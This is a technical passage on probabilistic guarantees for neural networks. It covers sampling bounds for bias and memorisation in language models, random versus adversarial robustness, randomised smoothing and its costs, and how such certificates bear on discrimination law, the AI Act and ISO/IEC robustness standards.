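A language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, usually picking each token at random according to probabilities it calculates. Proving a property for all possible prompts is infeasible for large models, but the sampling methods above need only prompts and answers.

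To estimate an upper limit on the rate of biased answers, an engineer draws prompts from a stated distribution, such as combinations of job descriptions, CVs and names, and has a person or another program judge each answer. If the judge marks 20 of 1,000 answers as biased, an exact binomial calculation gives an upper limit of about 3.3% with 99% confidence. This limit applies only to one version of the model with fixed settings, to prompts from that distribution, and to bias as the judge defines it. If the judge misses half of the biased answers, the true rate may be twice as high.

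Random answers complicate the flip test. Suppose a model recommends each applicant with 90% probability, regardless of name. If the engineer changes the name on a CV and asks again, the two answers will differ 18% of the time, although the name had no effect. A single pair with different answers is therefore not a counterexample. The engineer has to ask about each version many times and compare the rates, so individual fairness becomes a comparison of probabilities.

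Engineers with access to a model's token probabilities can often calculate exactly how likely it is to reproduce a copyrighted passage, without sampling. The probability that the model continues a prompt with the passage is the product of the probabilities of the passage's tokens, each given the prompt and all the earlier tokens. Running the model once on the prompt and the passage gives all these token probabilities. If each of 50 tokens has a probability of 99%, the model reproduces the passage in 61% of attempts. At 90% per token, it does so in about 0.5% of attempts, or once in 194 on average, so a tester who tried the prompt ten times would probably miss it.

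The result covers one prompt, one exact wording and one setting for how the model chooses its tokens. A copy with a single changed comma counts as a different text, so the figure is a lower limit on the probability of a recognisable copy. To extend the result to a whole book, an engineer can draw passages at random, calculate the probability for each and apply Hoeffding's bound to the average. With 26,492 passages, the average is accurate to within one percentage point at 99% confidence. The average can be low even if the model reproduces a few passages almost every time, so the highest probabilities need to be examined separately.

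## What a probabilistic guarantee is worth against an attacker and in law

Most of the guarantees so far limit how often a network breaks its rule on inputs drawn at random, but an attacker chooses the input. Suppose a certificate tolerates a violation rate of 0.5% and the network is exactly at that limit. An attacker who tries random inputs will find a violating one within 1,000 tries 99% of the time. The attacker can then resubmit that input, and the network will break the rule every time.

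### What random tests miss

An attacker who can follow the gradient needs far fewer tries. Take the linear image classifier with 150,528 weights of 0.01 or −0.01, and suppose its margin on some photograph is 1. The worst change of one brightness level per number lowers the output by 5.9. If each number instead goes up or down by one level at random, the standard deviation of the output is only

√150,528 × 0.01 / 255 ≈ 0.015

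The margin is about 66 times as large. By Hoeffding's bound, fewer than one in 10^900 random changes reverse the decision, so no feasible amount of random sampling would find one. An attacker can reverse it by changing only about 25,500 of the numbers (17%) by one level each.

Real networks show the same pattern. *PRBench* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) compares training methods on 229 networks, measuring how often random noise changes a decision and how often an attack does. The table gives the results for one network design on CIFAR-10. The noise changes each pixel value by up to 0.03, or about 8 brightness levels. The noise column covers only images that the network classifies correctly without noise.

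| Training | Accuracy on unaltered images | Decisions kept under random noise | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 94.85% | 97.64% | 0% |
| With random noise | 94.17% | 99.12% | 0% |
| Adversarial | 83.83% | 99.63% | 46.34% |

All three networks would usually pass a random test with a tolerance of 5%, although AutoAttack defeats two of them on every image. Training with random noise increased resistance to noise but not to the attack. Adversarial training increased resistance to both, but lowered accuracy on unaltered images by 11 percentage points.

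### When failures come from noise

Many systems have no attacker. Dirt on a lens or a faulty sensor doesn't look for the worst possible change, and a network that fails on one noisy input in a billion may be perfectly usable. Mangal, Nori and Orso (2019), in *Robustness of Neural Networks*, argue that in such settings local robustness is both too strong and too weak. It is too strong because it forbids failures on inputs that hardly ever occur, and too weak because it covers only the inputs that somebody chose to check. They propose a probabilistic version of global robustness:

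P(‖N(x) − N(x′)‖ ≤ k·‖x − x′‖, given that ‖x − x′‖ ≤ r) ≥ 1 − ε

Here x and x′ are independent draws from the distribution of real inputs, and k limits how fast the output may change. The outputs must also be close for all but a fraction ε of nearby pairs.

This definition suits networks with a few inputs better than it suits image classifiers. Two photographs drawn independently are almost never within 8 brightness levels of each other in all 150,528 pixel values, so the condition would cover little besides near-duplicates. Most later work instead adds random noise to one real input, as *PRBench* does.

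In *Checking Probabilistic Properties of Neural Networks via Symbolic Methods and Sampling*, the same three researchers add that training is random, so a trained network is very unlikely to behave correctly on every input. This is a good reason to expect violations, but it doesn't make them acceptable. Their stronger argument is that a single counterexample cannot show that a network fails too often, and a proof that covers every input is more than the user needs.

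*Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) argues that learning to resist every small change can require arbitrarily many training examples, whereas learning to resist most of them requires no more than ordinary training does. The advantage is less clear in practice. When *PRBench* raised the noise to 0.12, four times the earlier level, the adversarially trained network kept 94.85% of its decisions and the one trained on random noise kept 70.48%. Zhang and colleagues tentatively conclude that there may be little need for separate training methods aimed at random changes, although those methods preserve more accuracy on unaltered images.

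The worst-case standard also counts some failures that a person would not. In *False Positives in Robustness Checking of Neural Networks*, Afzal, Gupta and colleagues manually checked counterexamples that α,β-CROWN had found for changes of up to 0.03. They judged that the altered image did resemble the class the network predicted in 79 of 695 counterexamples for one digit network and 35 of 615 for one CIFAR-10 network. (The first figure is 11.4%, although the paper prints 12.86%.) Around nine in ten counterexamples were therefore genuine mistakes, so this objection weakens the worst-case standard only slightly.

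The choice between the two standards depends mainly on whether anyone gains from a failure. Someone trying to get a banned image past a filter, or to defraud a network that decides on loans, will search for an input that breaks the rule, so the owner of such a system learns very little from a random test.

### A worst-case guarantee from random samples

Randomised smoothing uses random samples to rule out every change within a radius, including the worst one. It does this by replacing the original network with a new classifier:

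1. Make many copies of the input and add random noise to each. The noise on every number follows a normal distribution with standard deviation σ.
2. Run the original network on all the copies.
3. Return the most common decision.

Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, prove how far an attacker must move the input to change this majority decision. If the original network gives the decision with probability p under the noise, and p is above one half, the majority stays the same for every change with a Euclidean length below

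σ·Φ⁻¹(p)

In a normal distribution, a share p of the values lies below the point Φ⁻¹(p) standard deviations above the mean. For p = 0.99, Φ⁻¹(p) is 2.326, so with σ = 0.25 the radius is about 0.58.

The proof is based on the network that is easiest to attack among all those that give decision A on 99% of the noisy copies. This network has a flat boundary at right angles to the attacker's change. Only 1% of the noise lands beyond this boundary, so the boundary must be 2.326σ from the input, which is 0.58. Decision A keeps its majority until the attacker has moved the input to the boundary. Any other network with the same p is at least as hard to attack, so the guarantee holds whatever the network's design.

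The original network can therefore be wrong on 1% of the noisy copies without weakening the guarantee. In the running example, with σ = 0.1, the network approves about 98.9% of noisy copies of (0.6, 0.6), which gives a radius of 0.23, larger than the original network's Euclidean radius of 0.212. At (0.76, 0.76), which is 0.226 away, the original network rejects the request but the smoothed classifier approves it. The guarantee applies only to the smoothed classifier, and it establishes that the decision is stable, not that it is correct.

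Smoothing also detects the weakness of the linear classifier that the random test missed. Noise with σ = 0.25 moves that classifier's output by about 0.97, so only 85% of the noisy copies keep the decision and the certified radius is 0.26. Changing every number by one brightness level has a Euclidean length of 1.52, which is outside that radius, so smoothing correctly does not certify the decision against this change. Smoothing detects the weakness because of the size of its noise, which has a typical length of 97, several hundred times the certified radius. Cohen and colleagues prove that the radius is exact for linear classifiers.

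### What smoothing costs

Nobody can calculate p exactly for a large network, so the procedure estimates a lower limit from samples, which brings back the failure probability δ. If 1,379 noisy copies all get the same decision, the zero-failure test gives 99.9% confidence that p is at least 0.995, and the radius for σ = 0.25 is 0.64. If 100,000 copies all agree, the radius is 0.95, so about 73 times as many copies make the radius only 48% larger. The samples that estimate p must be separate from those that select the decision, for the same reason that a chosen region needs fresh samples.

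These figures also show why the choice of σ is difficult. With σ = 0.25, not even 100,000 unanimous copies can certify a radius of 1. A larger σ can, but it hides more of the image. On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues reported the following results, choosing the best σ for each radius:

| Radius | σ | Correct and certified | Correct, without attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.25 | 49% | 67% |
| 1 | 0.50 | 37% | 57% |
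| 2 | 0.50 | 19% | 57% |
| 3 | 1.00 | 12% | 44% |

*Dual Randomized Smoothing* (Sun, Mao and Vechev, 2025) uses a second smoothed network to choose σ for each image, instead of using one compromise value for all images. Either network can fail, so each is allotted half of δ. The method improved certified accuracy on ImageNet at radii of 0.5, 1 and 1.5. A change of length 1 can alter one number across its whole range, or a thousand numbers by 8 brightness levels each. On CIFAR-10, the method increased the computation for each decision by about 60%.

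Smoothing is much weaker under the maximum distance. With a Euclidean radius of 0.58, the guarantee covers changes to all 150,528 numbers at once only if each changes by less than 0.0015, or 0.4 of a brightness level. Attackers are commonly allowed 4 or 8 levels. *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness* (Kumar, Levine and colleagues, 2020) proves that, for a broad class of noise distributions, the guaranteed radius under the maximum distance shrinks at least as fast as one over the square root of the number of inputs. *Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (2020) shows that no other noise avoids this limit if the method uses only p. Cohen and colleagues point out that larger images remain recognisable under stronger noise, which makes up for part of the loss.

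The other drawback of smoothing is the number of runs it needs. Park, Joe-Wong and colleagues (2026), in *RRISE*, calculate that certifying 50,000 ImageNet images with up to 100,000 runs each takes more than 1,500 hours on a graphics processor. The main alternative needs only one run and has no δ. It restricts every layer so that two outputs are never further apart than the two inputs, so the margin directly gives a radius. For years this worked poorly on large images. Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, scaled it up to two billion parameters and certified 41.2% of ImageNet images at a radius of 0.14 and 22.4% at a radius of 1. Smoothing still certifies more images. It had already reached 37% at a radius of 1 in 2019, and Zargarbashi, Akhondzadeh and Bojchevski (2026), in *Should We Pay This Much for Robustness?*, report 56.1% at 0.14 with 2,000 runs per image.

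Several groups are trying to reduce the computation that smoothing requires. Lin, Mazumder and colleagues (2026), in *Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness*, replace most of the sampling with a formula and cut the computation almost tenfold. Seferis, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models*, extend smoothing to models that answer questions about images, and find that a hundredth or a thousandth of the usual number of samples is enough, with little loss.

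Some of the reduction in computation comes from weakening the guarantee. Park and colleagues train a second network to predict p in one run, then subtract a safety allowance set using held-out images. Certified accuracy stays within 0.84 percentage points of ordinary smoothing. But the allowance is reliable only for new images from the same source as the held-out ones, which excludes images an attacker has already altered.

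Zargarbashi and colleagues deal with this problem by calibrating for the worst change to each image. Their method needs 51 runs per image instead of 2,000, but it approves 56.1% of images, compared with 70.1% for full smoothing. Its guarantee is an average over images drawn at random. In their ImageNet experiment, the method may approve up to 5% of future images even though an attacker has changed the decision. The guarantee covers any change within the radius, but an attacker who can also choose the starting image can pick one from that 5%.

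For models that combine images and text, *Adversarial Attacks on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) notes that certificates mostly cover the component that processes the image. Certifying the whole path from image to written answer is still difficult.

### Which inputs the percentage counts

Inputs in use often differ from those in the test, and an attacker is the extreme case. If a network has a violation rate of ε under the test distribution, and no input is more than c times as likely in use as in the test, the violation rate in use is at most c·ε. If the test draws inputs uniformly but real inputs all come from 1% of the volume, c is at least 100, so a certified test rate of at most 0.5% is compatible with a rate of 50% or more in use. If an attacker always submits the same violating input, c is practically infinite.

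Mangal and colleagues suggest using a standard distribution when the real one is unknown. A uniform distribution can produce combinations missing from past records, but it is useless for images, because pixels drawn at random look like television static. Past records are closer to real use, but they go out of date. A draft international standard from ISO/IEC (2025) gives the example of a speech recogniser built for equal numbers of men and women whose speakers turn out to be 80% male. If such a system violated a property for 0.9% of men and 0.1% of women, its overall violation rate would rise from 0.5% to 0.74% without any change to the network.

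An average can also hide a high violation rate in a small group. Suppose a bank's network breaks a rule for 0.1% of applicants, all in a group that makes up 1% of applicants. The network then breaks the rule for 10% of that group, although the overall rate is well within a tolerance of 0.5%. A sample of 1,379 applicants would include only about 14 from the group.

Testing the group separately solves the problem with few samples. If the group's violation rate is 10%, 44 randomly chosen members would include at least one violation 99% of the time. Certifying a rate of at most 0.5% within the group takes 1,379 of its members. Sampling from all applicants instead would require an overall tolerance of 0.005% and about 138,000 samples for the same assurance. If the bank wants certificates for 20 groups, dividing δ by 20 raises the required sample to 1,976 per group.

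But the bank has to know which groups to test. A combination of attributes, such as age, sex and region, may put people at a disadvantage, and the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes. A search for violating inputs can help, because violations that cluster in one part of the data suggest a group to test with fresh samples.

### Rare breaches in law

Some laws apply to each decision separately. If a network rejects a woman's job application but would have accepted the same application from a man, her complaint under Title VII does not depend on how it treated other applicants. A car that runs one red light has broken a traffic rule, whatever its record at other junctions. A certificate with ε above zero cannot show compliance with such rules. With ε = 0.1%, a million decisions may include about 1,000 breaches, and each person affected can prove the breach by having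 the network rerun on both versions of the application.

The certificate could still matter for other questions, such as how widespread a problem is or whether the employer took reasonable care before using the network. Even there, the other side may reply that the employer could have avoided these breaches altogether by withholding the applicant's sex from the network or taking a majority vote over all values of that attribute. Where such a remedy reduces accuracy only slightly, tolerating even a 0.1% breach rate is hard to justify.

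Rules about rates, such as the four-fifths guideline, suit statistical evidence much better, because representative samples can show the range in which the ratio of selection rates lies. A certificate for the individual rule can also help, but only if the two groups' applications are otherwise alike, which they rarely are. When they are alike, and changing the protected attribute alters at most 0.5% of decisions, the groups' selection rates differ by at most 0.5 percentage points.

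The confidence level needs careful explanation in court because δ is not the probability that a certified network is unacceptable. A judge deciding what is more likely than not needs that probability, which also depends on how common unacceptable networks are and whether the company reported all its tests. If a company tested 1,000 unacceptable networks and showed the court only the one that passed, its certificate would look genuine.

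The third kind of rule requires appropriate care, as Article 15 of the AI Act does. Under such a rule, a certificate can document how robust a provider's network is to ordinary noise, but the provider must still justify the tolerance, the distribution and the groups tested. Article 15 also covers inputs designed to cause mistakes. The linear classifier shows that a random test provides almost no evidence about those, so the provider would need to test with strong attacks, use smoothing or supply a proof. If courts ask whether a lower risk was reasonably practicable, the provider would also have to show what a smaller ε would have cost, and no certificate contains that information.

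### What standards ask for

The international standards bodies ISO and IEC jointly publish a series on the robustness of neural networks, numbered 24029. ISO/IEC (2021) is a technical report that surveys the methods. ISO/IEC (2023) covers formal methods, which can produce a proof, a counterexample or an inconclusive result. The third part, on statistical methods, is the draft with the speech recogniser. According to ISO/IEC, it was still a draft after the national members voted on it.

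The draft allows a tolerated fraction. Under one of its methods, a network counts as robust if the probability of a violation is below a "critical probability". The assessor must set this number before the test, based on the task and context, and so cannot pick a convenient tolerance after seeing the results. But the draft gives no values, and this rule does not require a failure probability δ. Two assessors could therefore set the same critical probability and reach the same verdict, one after 100 samples and the other after 100,000.

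ISO/IEC also states that these statistical methods "are not sound". One example it cites, multilevel splitting, gives estimates with no stated failure probability. A network could therefore meet the draft's criterion without an (ε, δ) guarantee.

The draft measures the share of inputs that a network misclassifies when an attacker can change each one by up to a fixed amount. It lists the fast gradient sign method and projected gradient descent among the suitable attacks. Both can miss violations that a stronger attack finds, so an assessor should go beyond the draft and adapt the attack to the defence.

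Other requirements deal with the weaknesses of averages. Assessors must test each part of the intended domain against its own threshold and justify how they divided the domain. If they treat a small group of applicants as a separate part, a low overall average can no longer hide violations in that group. Once a network is in use, its operators must regularly collect representative data and repeat the tests with the same thresholds, more often where the risk is higher. They must also consider whether new hardware or a different order of arithmetic operations affects the results.

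Following these documents does not by itself establish compliance with the AI Act. Under the Act, a system that follows a harmonised European standard is presumed to meet the requirements that the standard covers. An ISO/IEC document gains that status only if the European standards bodies adopt it for this purpose and the Commission lists it in the EU's Official Journal.

Sampling falls far short when the tolerated risk is very small, as in aviation. Earlier collision-avoidance systems were tested on 1.5 million simulated encounters. Even if these had all been independent and free of violations, they would have shown, with 99.9% confidence, only that the system fails in at most 4.6 encounters per million. Under certification guidance for large airliners, a catastrophic failure should be rarer than about one in a billion flight hours. Showing this by simulation alone, at the same confidence,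 would take 6.9 billion simulated hours without a failure, and the result would still depend on how well the simulator matches real flights.
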